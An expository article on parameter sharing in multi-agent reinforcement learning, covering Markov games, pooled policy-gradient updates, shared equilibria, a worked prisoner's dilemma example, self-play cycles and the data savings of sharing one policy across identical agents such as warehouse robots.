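# Parameter sharing in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and when one policy can serve many identical agents

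## The basic setting of many agents and one policy

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in one environment. Each agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy. Practitioners often train a single policy on the experience of all the agents and give each agent a copy, which is known as parameter sharing. The case for parameter sharing is clearest when the agents are statistically identical, meaning that before an episode starts, each has the same probability distribution over the situations, abilities and goals it may get, even if they end up with different ones. Agents that differ in kind can also share a policy, but it then usually needs an input that identifies the agent.

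The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) opens its list of applications with warehouse robots, an example that suits parameter sharing well. Suppose twenty robots from one production line carry shelves to packing stations, and every morning somebody sets them down at random places on the floor.

### What a robot observes, does and gets paid for

The state is the complete description of the warehouse at one moment, including where every robot stands, what it carries and which orders are open. Each robot receives only part of this information, called its observation, which perhaps covers the few squares around it, its own load and its next destination. At each time step, the robot takes one of five actions: drive forward, turn left, turn right, wait, or lift or lower a shelf. The joint action is the list of actions that all twenty robots take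 at that step. The next state depends on the whole joint action, because two robots may try to drive into the same free square.

A policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. When the aisle ahead is clear, it might assign 0.9 to driving forward and split the rest among the other four actions. A single observation often doesn't contain enough information to choose well, and Amato (2024) warns in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that also use past ones. Many systems therefore give the policy the agent's history of observations and actions, or use a recurrent network, which keeps an updated summary of that history in its internal memory.

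After each step, the environment gives each agent a reward, which is a number. A team reward is the same for all agents, so every robot might get one point whenever any of them completes a delivery. With individual rewards, only the robot that made the delivery gets the point. Designers sometimes mix the two. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained with local rewards because they make it possible to tell more precisely which agents contributed to a success, but judged the results by the reward of the whole team.

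The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ the number of steps and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is the expected return

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a one-point delivery ten steps from now is worth about 0.90 today.

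One family of learning methods climbs this quantity directly. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the network that computes the policy. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the expected return fastest. For a single agent that observes the full state $s$, Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

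$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-B(s)\big)\big].$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and $B(s)$ is a baseline, typically the average return from that state. The gradient of the logarithm points towards weights that make $a$ more probable. The bracketed term scales this gradient and sets its sign. If turning left at a crowded junction leads to quicker deliveries than usual, the term is positive and left turns become more frequent there. Other methods learn the $Q$-values themselves, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value.

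When several agents learn at once, learning can settle at a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose robots keep meeting head-on in a narrow aisle. They can pass each other if they all keep right or all keep left. Each habit is an equilibrium, because a lone robot that switches sides only causes a jam. Keeping left is an equilibrium even if keeping right would be faster for everyone, say because the packing stations are on the right. Under a team reward, the best set of policies is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could gain by changing its own policy would also raise the team's return. But a team can get stuck in a worse equilibrium.

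### The Markov game

The standard formal model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Terry, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the version in which agents observe only part of the state. With the discount factor and the horizon written in, it is the tuple

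$$\mathcal{G}=\big\langle \mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}_i\},\ P,\ \{R_i\},\ \{\Omega_i\},\ \{O_i\},\ \gamma,\ H\big\rangle .$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}=\{1,\dots,N\}$ | the agents | twenty robots |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | possible states | every arrangement of robots, shelves and orders |
| $\mathcal{A}_i$ | actions open to agent $i$ | the five actions |
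| $P$ | probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | how the floor changes when all robots move at once |
| $R_i$ | reward of agent $i$ | points for deliveries |
| $\Omega_i$ | observations agent $i$ may get | what its sensors can report |
| $O_i$ | probability of each observation | sensor range and sensor noise |
| $\gamma,\ H$ | discount factor, number of steps | how much delay costs, length of a shift |

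If every agent observes the whole state, the two observation entries are unnecessary and the model is an ordinary Markov game. If all the $R_i$ are equal, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the setting of most cooperative work. The learning algorithm has no access to $P$, $R_i$ or $O_i$, so it learns by trying actions in a simulator or in the real environment.

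Exact solutions can be computed only for tiny problems. Amato describes finding the best joint policy of a finite Dec-POMDP as essentially doubly exponential, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. Researchers usually use approximate learning instead.

### What full sharing means

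Robots that act independently of one another, each on its own history, have a joint policy that splits into factors. *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026) defines it as a product with one factor for each agent:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid h_1,\dots,h_N)=\pi_{\theta_1}(a_1\mid h_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_{\theta_N}(a_N\mid h_N),$$

where $a_i$ is the action that agent $i$ takes at a given moment and $h_i$ is its history up to then. In general each robot has its own weights $\theta_i$. Full parameter sharing sets

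$$\theta_1=\theta_2=\dots=\theta_N=\theta$$

and adjusts this one $\theta$ with the experience of all $N$ agents, in a pooled update. Both halves matter. A company that trains one robot alone and then installs its software in nineteen others has identical policies, but it has not done parameter sharing, because the other nineteen contributed nothing to the learning. Under partial sharing, agents have only some weights in common, or only some of the agents share.

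The equation also limits which combinations of policies the robots can have. If each of twenty robots could have any of $K$ policies, separate policies would allow $K^{20}$ combinations. Full sharing allows only the $K$ combinations in which every robot has the same policy, so the search is far smaller. The main theoretical question about the method is whether one of those $K$ combinations is as good as the best of the $K^{20}$.

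### A central controller and separate policies

A shared policy differs from a central controller, which is a single program that receives the observations of all twenty robots and issues all twenty actions. A central controller can do more in principle, since it can send robot 4 left because of something only robot 11 has detected. But it needs a fast and reliable link to every robot at every step, and it scales badly. With five actions each, twenty robots have $5^{20}$ joint actions, about 95 trillion. Gupta and colleagues partly solve this by having the controller output a separate set of probabilities for each robot, which reduces the 95 trillion outputs to a hundred. The input is still the joint observation, though, and the number of possible joint observations grows exponentially with the number of robots.

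Each robot can instead learn its own policy, which Gupta and colleagues call concurrent learning. They acknowledge that this makes specialised roles easier to learn. However, the robots don't learn from each other's experience, and each one has to learn while the other nineteen keep changing their behaviour. Terry and colleagues illustrate the second problem with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice adapts to Bob, Bob then adapts to the new Alice, and what Alice had learned about Bob is now slightly wrong. This problem is called non-stationarity.

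When robots share a policy, what one robot learns about a blocked aisle improves the policy they all use, so the fleet usually needs less experience than separate learners would. There is only one network to train and store, however many robots there are, and a replacement robot can start work with a copy of it.

### Training together, acting alone

Most cooperative methods now use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use any information, including the full state and the other agents' observations and policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The idea predates reinforcement learning with neural networks. Amato traces it from the economic theory of teams in the 1950s, in which one plans for the whole team and then gives each member a part of the plan, through the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs. He also notes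 that nobody has formally defined the scheme, and he includes any method whose training uses information that agents will lack when they act.

A typical use of this freedom is the critic, a second network that estimates the expected return and so supplies the $Q$-value or the baseline in the policy gradient. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave the critic global information that no agent has. This is possible because the critic is needed only during training. The policy network, which runs on the robots, takes local observations.

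Parameter sharing is one way to use this scheme, but the scheme does not require it. MADDPG, for example, trains a separate policy for every agent, each with a critic that takes in every agent's observations and actions. Sharing also does not require a critic with global information. In independent PPO, both the policy and the critic use only local inputs, but Amato still counts it as centralised training when the agents share their networks, because pooling their data in one set of weights is a form of centralisation. Robots that must learn on the job with no link between them therefore cannot share weights.

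The word "centralised" causes some confusion. Terry and colleagues call parameter sharing the most centralised kind of learning, judging centralisation by how fast information passes between policies during training. Gupta and colleagues write that under parameter sharing "the control is decentralized but the learning is not".

### One policy, different behaviour

Copies of one policy behave identically only if they receive identical inputs, and robots on a warehouse floor rarely do. Robot 4 is empty and stands under a full shelf. Robot 11 is carrying a shelf and has a packing station on its left. With the same weights, the network assigns a high probability to lifting for robot 4's observation and to turning left for robot 11's.

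Copies of the policy can also act differently because their memories differ. Two robots may face the same empty aisle when only one has just come from a blocked junction. In a recurrent network, each copy keeps its own memory, so the two robots can choose different routes. A designer can also add an agent label, such as the robot's number, to each observation. The shared policy can then treat robot 4 and robot 11 differently even when everything else is equal. Terry and colleagues prove that with such labels, and with observations and actions padded to a common size, one shared policy can be optimal even for agents of different kinds.

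Without any such difference, the copies assign the same probabilities to the same actions. They may still sample different actions, but nothing coordinates those choices. Chu and Ye consider this sameness an advantage. They reason that if there is an optimal policy that acts on the local observation, every agent should do the same thing when it observes the same thing. This assumes that a single policy is optimal for every agent, which is true for robots that only have to find their own shelves but doubtful for two robots that reach a one-lane junction together.

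### Where the practice came from

The idea goes back at least to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), which studied simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter observed the relative position of the nearest prey within its field of view. In one experiment, two hunters used and updated the same policy. They learned faster than two independent hunters, though both pairs ended up equally good. The setup differed from today's in that Tan assumed one agent kept the policy, while the other sent it an observation at every step and received an action. Each action still depended on only one hunter's observation, so there was no central controller. Tan also tried letting hunters keep separate policies and average them periodically, and remarked that sharing policies works only for homogeneous agents, whereas agents of different kinds can still exchange records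 of their experiences.

The modern form appears in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016), where agents had to invent a way of signalling to one another. In one variant, all the agents learned a single shared recurrent network. Each agent ran its own copy with its own memory and received its own index as an input.

A year later Gupta and colleagues compared parameter sharing with centralized control and separate policies, and chose it for the rest of their work because it scaled best. Chu and Ye applied parameter sharing to MADDPG and distinguished between sharing the policy and sharing the critic. One variant shares both, another shares the policy but gives each agent its own critic, and a third shares the policy and the lower layers of the critic.

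Terry and colleagues credit these two papers with introducing parameter sharing, and Gupta's with the first use of agent labels, but Foerster's paper did both earlier. In 2020 Terry and colleagues described sharing as uncommon, but it soon spread. Yu and colleagues used it in every benchmark task except one, in which agents differ in what they observe and do. They call agents "homogeneous" if they have the same sets of possible observations and actions, which is a weaker condition than being interchangeable. By 2024 Amato was writing that many cooperative methods rely on sharing, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists it as a common technique, including the use of an agent index. Recent work tends to justify it in a sentence. For example, *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a way the method fails, but still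 has a whole population learn and act through one network for scalability and data efficiency.

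## How one policy is trained on the experience of every agent

A program that trains a shared policy works much like one that trains a single agent. At the start of each round, every agent receives a copy of the current weights. The agents act in the environment together for one or more episodes, and the program records each agent's observations, actions and rewards as a separate sequence. It then computes one update from all the sequences, as if a single agent had collected them one after another.

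```
choose starting weights θ (policy) and φ (critic)
repeat:
    give each agent i = 1..N a copy of θ
    for each of B episodes:
        reset the environment and every agent's history h_i
        for t = 0 .. H-1:
            each agent i draws an action a_i from π_θ( · | h_i)
            the environment carries out all N actions at once
            each agent i gets a reward r_i and a new observation
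            append (h_i, a_i, r_i) to agent i's sequence
    for each of the B·N sequences, at every step t:
        G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...
        A_t = G_t - V_φ(critic's input at step t)
    g = average over the B·N sequences of  Σ_t γ^t A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)
    θ ← θ + α g                        (α is the step size)
    adjust φ to bring V_φ closer to G_t
until the return stops rising
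```

With twenty robots and fifty episodes of 200 steps, the average covers 1,000 sequences and 200,000 decisions. The line that computes $g$ contains nothing about the other nineteen robots, which affect the update only through this robot's observations and rewards.

Practical methods use the same loop but update the policy more cautiously. Gupta and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which searches for the best new policy within a fixed statistical distance of the old one. Yu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes several passes over each batch. Its objective depends on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved more than a set amount away from 1 in the direction that increases the objective, moving it further brings no additional increase. Both methods put all agents' sequences into one batch.

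### What the agents can share

Agents usually share the policy network, but methods based on $Q$-values have no separate policy, so their agents share the $Q$-network instead. All agents' experiences go into one replay memory, a store of past steps from which the program draws random batches.

Agents can share the critic as well. This causes no problems under a team reward, because the expected return from a given state is the same for every agent. With individual rewards, a robot about to deliver has a higher expected return than one stuck in a queue, but a critic that receives the same description of the warehouse for both robots produces the same estimate for both. Chu and Ye therefore give each agent its own critic when rewards are individual. They tested this on a task in which walking robots carry a package together and may be penalised individually for falling. Sharing the policy but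 not the critic was one of the two best methods, while sharing both did poorly.

Another solution is to keep one critic and specify in its input which agent to evaluate. Yu and colleagues compared several inputs for a central critic in StarCraft battles. Joining all the agents' observations into one list worked badly, especially with many agents. The game's summary of the global state worked better, but it leaves out details such as which actions a particular unit has available. Combining the global state with the observation of the agent being evaluated worked best.

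A central critic makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction. If a robot completes a delivery because the aisle happened to be empty, a critic whose input includes the empty aisle predicts the high return, and the robot's last turn gets no undeserved credit. Subtracting the prediction from the return introduces no bias as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the action being judged. The benefit varies widely. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, Yu and colleagues gave the critic the hidden cards. With two players, the central critic scored 23.89 points and a critic with local information scored 24.00, almost no difference. With five players, the central critic scored 23.04 and the local one 20.75. The two were about equal in most of their StarCraft battles, but in a battle of 27 units against 30, the win rate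 was 93.8% with the best central critic and 69.5% without one.

### Why pooling works with a team reward

Let $J_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)$ be the expected return of agent $i$ when agent 1 runs weights $\theta_1$, agent 2 runs $\theta_2$, and so on. Agent $i$'s sequence gives an estimate of $\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i$, how its return changes when only its own weights change.

Since the joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, its logarithm is a sum:

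$$\log \pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid h_1,\dots,h_N)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid h_i).$$

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014) used this fact to prove that if agents with separate policies and a team reward each follow their own gradient, the team takes exactly the same steps as a central learner that adjusts all the policies together. Differentiating the sum with respect to agent 3's weights removes every term except agent 3's, so agent 3 can compute its gradient without information about what the others chose. The result requires the agents to learn simultaneously.

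Under full sharing no term disappears, because all of them contain the same $\theta$. Write $J$ for the common return and $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\dots,\theta)$ for its value when everyone runs the shared policy. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla F(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta_i}J(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)\Big|_{\theta_1=\dots=\theta_N=\theta}.$$

Each agent's sequence gives an estimate of one term on the right. The terms sum to the exact gradient of the team's return with respect to the shared weights, and averaging them instead only makes the step $N$ times shorter. The pooled update therefore optimizes the team's return, although like any gradient method it may stop at a local optimum.

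The drawback of a team reward is noise, because the program multiplies each robot's gradient by the return of the whole fleet, and the robot had no part in most of that return. Gupta and colleagues report that local rewards can drastically shorten training for this reason, but local rewards also change what the update maximises.

### Why pooling can fail with individual rewards

The owner of the fleet presumably wants the highest average return, $W(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i J_i(\theta,\dots,\theta)$. When $\theta$ changes, every robot's behaviour changes, and each change can affect every robot's reward:

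$$\nabla W(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta_j}J_i .$$

The pooled update contains only the terms with $i=j$, which for twenty robots is 20 terms out of 400. The other 380 describe how one robot's behaviour affects another robot's reward, for instance when a robot blocks an aisle to finish its own delivery sooner. If the robots hardly affect one another, these terms are close to zero and omitting them does little harm. A better critic doesn't restore them, since it only reduces the noise in the terms that are present.

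A prisoner's dilemma shows how wrong the direction can be. Two copies of one policy each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player that cooperates with probability $y$, against an opponent that cooperates with probability $x$, expects

$$u(y,x)=3yx+5(1-y)x+(1-y)(1-x)=1+4x-y-xy .$$

Both copies cooperate with the same probability $p$, which is the only weight of the policy. Each copy's sequence estimates the derivative of $u$ with respect to its own probability $y$, which is $-(1+x)$. At $x=y=p$, the pooled gradient is therefore

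$$-(1+p).$$

This is negative for every $p$. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if the opponent defects, so it earns $2p+(1-p)=1+p$ more on average. Training drives $p$ to 0, where each copy gets 1.

The average payoff of two players that both cooperate with probability $p$ is $u(p,p)=1+3p-p^2$. Its derivative is

$$3-2p,$$

which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Following this gradient drives $p$ to 1, where each copy gets 3. The two gradients differ by $4-p$, which is what a player gains per unit of extra cooperation by its opponent. The table starts both methods at $p=0.5$ with a step size of 0.1 and keeps $p$ between 0 and 1.

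| Updates made | Own reward: $p$ | Payoff to each | Average payoff: $p$ | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 | 0.70 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 |

Copies of one policy learn to defect against each other even though whatever one learns, the other learns too. This happens because the update only compares the rewards that followed cooperation with those that followed defection. The opponent draws its action independently, so in the data a player's cooperation never makes its opponent's cooperation more likely. The remedy in this game is to give each copy the average of the two copies' rewards. Both copies then share a team reward, and their gradients add up to $3-2p$.

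### The pooled update as one agent's improvement

If the pooled update doesn't maximise the average return, what does it do? Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, answered this question for agents with individual rewards. Let $V_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the expected return of agent $i$ when it runs policy $\pi_1$ and all the others run $\pi_2$. Averaging over the agents gives

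$$\widehat V(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i(\pi_1,\pi_2),$$

the expected return of a randomly chosen agent that runs $\pi_1$ among others that run $\pi_2$. They prove that the expected pooled gradient is the gradient of $\widehat V$ with respect to its first argument only, evaluated where both arguments are the current policy.

On average, the pooled update is therefore equivalent to picking one agent at random, taking a step that improves its own reward while the others keep the current policy, and copying the changed policy to every agent. Using every agent's sequence reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction. Chu and Ye trained this way, drawing one agent at random for each update and adjusting the shared networks from that agent's point of view.

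The procedure has nowhere left to go when no single agent could gain by leaving the shared policy. Vadori and colleagues call such a policy a shared equilibrium. Formally, $\pi^*$ is a shared equilibrium if

$$\widehat V(\pi,\pi^*)\le\widehat V(\pi^*,\pi^*)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

This is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of a game between two imaginary players, each of whom chooses a whole policy. One player stands for the randomly picked agent and the other for everyone else. The paper compares this to asking two people to submit chess programs before a coin toss decides who plays White. A good program has to play well as either colour, just as a shared policy has to work for whatever type an agent draws at the start of an episode.

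For homogeneous agents, $\widehat V$ equals any single agent's return, so a shared equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which all agents use the same policy, such as mutual defection. When agents differ, the definition rules out only deviations that raise the average return across agents. A shared policy that doesn't take an agent's label or type as input can therefore be a shared equilibrium even if one particular agent would do better with another policy.

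Labels close this gap if the network can give each label its own behaviour. Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* that shared equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. If agent 7 could gain by changing its policy, changing the shared policy for label 7 alone would raise the average in $\widehat V$, so the old policy was not a shared equilibrium. If each label also has its own weights, the pooled update is the same as independent learning.

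An equilibrium can be a poor result, even with a team reward. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two self-driving taxis. One large group of people wants to go home, another wants to go to work, and each group needs both taxis. The team gets a reward of 1 if the taxis choose the same group and 0 otherwise. If both taxis choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can raise the expected reward by changing its policy alone, because the other will still choose the same group only half the time. The coin toss is therefore an equilibrium, and the pooled gradient there is zero, but its expected reward of 0.5 is the lowest of any policy the taxis could share. In practice, sampling noise would push training off this point, and the gradient would then move both taxis towards the same choice.

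An equilibrium among self-interested agents is useful for some purposes but not others. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, listed policy sharing among methods that generally don't apply to competitive or mixed settings. The two papers on shared equilibria, however, used one policy to simulate competing merchants and currency dealers. For their purpose, a market model should produce an outcome in which no dealer can profit by acting differently, but the owner of a warehouse fleet has no reason to want such an outcome if it delivers fewer shelves.

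### Self-play and cycles

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which a program improves one player against copies of itself, then updates the copies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss, both players can use one policy. From one player's perspective, the other is part of the environment, so an ordinary single-agent method can do the training. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by self-play. Vadori and colleagues point out that parameter sharing is self-play in the game with payoff $\widehat V$, where the learner's opponent in a fleet of twenty is the group of nineteen copies.

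The connection matters because self-play has a well-known weakness. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces it to an assumption of transitivity, which is that if each new policy beats the last one, it should also beat all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. Against copies that mostly play rock, the policy improves by playing more paper. Once all the copies play paper, it improves by switching to scissors, and then to rock again, so it ends up where it began even though each update helped against the current opponents.

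To rule out such cycles, Vadori and colleagues assume what they call extended transitivity. It requires a bounded measure of skill, $\Phi$, that rises whenever an agent finds a worthwhile improvement against copies of its old policy. For each $\varepsilon>0$ there must be some $\delta>0$ such that

$$\widehat V(\pi',\pi)-\widehat V(\pi,\pi)>\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)>\delta .$$

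Every improvement larger than $\varepsilon$ raises $\Phi$ by more than $\delta$, and $\Phi$ is bounded, so only finitely many such improvements are possible. Training that keeps making them therefore converges to a policy from which no deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$. Rock-paper-scissors has no such $\Phi$, because paper would need a higher value than rock, scissors higher than paper, and rock higher than scissors.

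The 2022 paper extends the proof to gradient steps and gives an explicit bound on how many updates it takes to get within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium. The main version needs exact gradients, finitely many states, actions and types, and a separate parameter for every combination of them. The proofs also cover certain kinds of gradient noise, but not the neural networks that people use in practice.

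The prisoner's dilemma satisfies extended transitivity. If $\Phi=-p$, so that skill means readiness to defect, every gain larger than $\varepsilon$ raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence, in this case to mutual defection. The example also casts doubt on a practical test proposed by Vadori and colleagues, which checks that the shared policy's reward rises more or less steadily during training. Extended transitivity holds here even though the reward falls from 3 to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, two copies of one policy always average zero against each other, so the reward curve is flat whether the policy is cycling or has converged.

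### The moving target

The non-stationarity that Alice and Bob faced is also called the moving-target problem. Each update relies on the other agents continuing to behave as they did when the data was collected, but by the next round they have changed.

Sharing removes one part of this problem. Because there is only one policy, an agent's partners can't learn something different from what it learns itself. But the other agents still change after every update, and they now all change in the same direction at once. In another version of the taxi game from Emmons and colleagues, for example, each group needs only one taxi, and the team gets 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they choose the same group. If both drive to work with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $1+2p-2p^2$, and the sum of the two taxis' gradients is $2-4p$.

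Suppose both taxis mostly go home, with $p=0.1$, so that the payoff is 1.18. If only one taxi switched to 0.9, the payoff would rise to 1.82. A step of size 0.5 along the summed gradient moves both to 0.9, and the payoff is still 1.18. The next update moves both back to 0.1, and the two updates repeat forever. With a step size of 0.1, $p$ goes from 0.1 to 0.26, then 0.36, and settles at 0.5, where the payoff is 1.5.

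Under a team reward, a small enough step along the exact gradient raises the team's return even though all the agents change at once, because the gradient accounts for all their changes to first order. Peshkin and colleagues proved that the same holds for separate learners if they learn simultaneously from fresh data. The return can still fall when steps are large, estimates are noisy or data is old. With individual rewards there is no such guarantee, and every small step can lower everyone's return, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

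Yu and colleagues shared weights in nearly all their tasks and still found that training suffered when each update changed the policy too much. Single-agent PPO commonly makes tens of passes over each batch, but in their StarCraft experiments 15 passes consistently led to worse policies, while 5 or 10 worked well. Tighter limits on the change in action probabilities also made the results more stable. They suggest that fewer passes and tighter limits help by slowing the change in the other agents' behaviour, but they varied these settings without measuring whether that change was the cause.

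Old data is a particular concern for methods with a replay memory. Gupta and colleagues warn that when agents learn separately, stored experience can quickly become obsolete as the others change their behaviour. The same should apply to a shared policy, because the memory contains steps that the agents took alongside older copies of that policy. Even so, Terry, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got their highest score on a pursuit task from a shared $Q$-network with a replay memory.

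That paper is an early version of *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and it also contains a theoretical argument that sharing nearly eliminates the moving-target problem. The argument uses a model in which each agent has some information about the environment and about each other agent. At every step, the agent gains information but loses some of what it knew about the others, because they have learned too. A centralisation coefficient $\mathcal K$ sets how fast information passes between agents. Terry and colleagues set $\mathcal K=1$ for parameter sharing, reasoning that agents with the same network always have the latest information about each other. They then derive a minimum number of steps for learning to finish, which is very large when $\mathcal K$ is small and close to the single-agent figure when $\mathcal K=1$.

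The later version dropped this argument, which has two weaknesses. First, a lower bound can show that learning with little centralisation is slow, but a small lower bound for sharing doesn't show that sharing is fast. Second, although the shared weights contain everything about the other agents' current policy, the update doesn't use this information. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two copies have identical weights, but each still learns as if the other's behaviour were fixed.

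The early version also reports experiments with eleven learning methods, and sharing beat fully independent learning every time. These results can't be used to measure how much sharing helps with the moving target, because a shared policy also learns from every agent's experience, while each independent learner has only its own.

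## How much data and memory sharing saves

Sharing one policy among $N$ agents reduces the samples, weights and exploration needed. With twenty robots, each episode yields twenty sequences, the program stores one network instead of twenty, and one robot's discovery reaches all of them at the next update. The saving in weights is about a factor of $N$. The saving in samples is usually smaller, and the saving in exploration can be larger or smaller than $N$.

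### Why N agents are not worth N times the data

*Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) says that parameter sharing effectively multiplies the batch size by the number of matching agents. Sharing does yield that many times more sequences, but the extra ones come from the same episodes. If a rush of orders jams the packing stations, all twenty robots have a slow shift, and their twenty sequences record the same rush.

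Let $X_i$ be robot $i$'s contribution to one component of the pooled gradient. Suppose every contribution has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two from the same episode have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N X_i\right)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)r\big).$$

An average of $n$ independent contributions has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

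$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | 10 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

As the fleet grows, the information it gathers per episode approaches that of $1/r$ independent robots. At a correlation of 0.1, no fleet provides more information than ten independent robots, and going from 10 robots to 100 doesn't even double the information in an episode. Adding episodes has no such limit, because separate episodes are independent. Fifty episodes with twenty robots yield 1,000 sequences, which at $r=0.1$ contain as much information as about 345 independent ones. Doubling the number of episodes doubles that figure, while doubling the number of robots raises it by only about 18%. The correlation can also be negative,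 for instance when robots compete for a fixed number of orders, and then the fleet provides more information than $N$ independent robots.

A team reward imposes a similar limit for a different reason. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximate the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as

$$\sigma_{\text{self}}^2+(N-1)\,\sigma_{\text{others}}^2 .$$

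The first term comes from the agent's own random choices and the second from everyone else's, which also affect the common return. When agents have separate weights, the batch therefore has to grow with $N$ just to keep the error constant. Full sharing averages $N$ of these estimates. If their errors are otherwise uncorrelated, and each agent's influence on the return stays the same size as the team grows, the variance of the average is

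$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{self}}^2+(N-1)\,\sigma_{\text{others}}^2}{N},$$

which approaches $\sigma_{\text{others}}^2$ and not zero. Pooling cancels the growth in noise but leaves little over for faster learning. If $\sigma_{\text{others}}^2$ is a tenth of $\sigma_{\text{self}}^2$, the effective numbers are the same as in the 0.1 row of the table.

Individual rewards avoid this noise. When agents don't affect one another at all, *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) treats each sample of the whole system as $N$ smaller samples. The standard policy gradient can't use this structure, and the number of samples it needs grows with $N^2$.

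### Where theorems guarantee the full saving

The clearest results are for agents that don't interact. In federated reinforcement learning, each agent learns in its own copy of an environment and periodically sends what it has learned to a server, which combines the results. The agents' samples are independent, so $r=0$.

Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, prove a saving proportional to the number of agents. Their $M$ agents each have a simulator of the same finite environment and average their $Q$-values from time to time. Up to logarithmic factors, it is enough for each agent to draw

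$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,h^3}{M\varepsilon^3}$$

samples to estimate the best long-run average reward to within $\varepsilon$. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $h$ measures how much the starting state matters in the long run. Twenty agents need a twentieth of the samples each, so the total stays the same.

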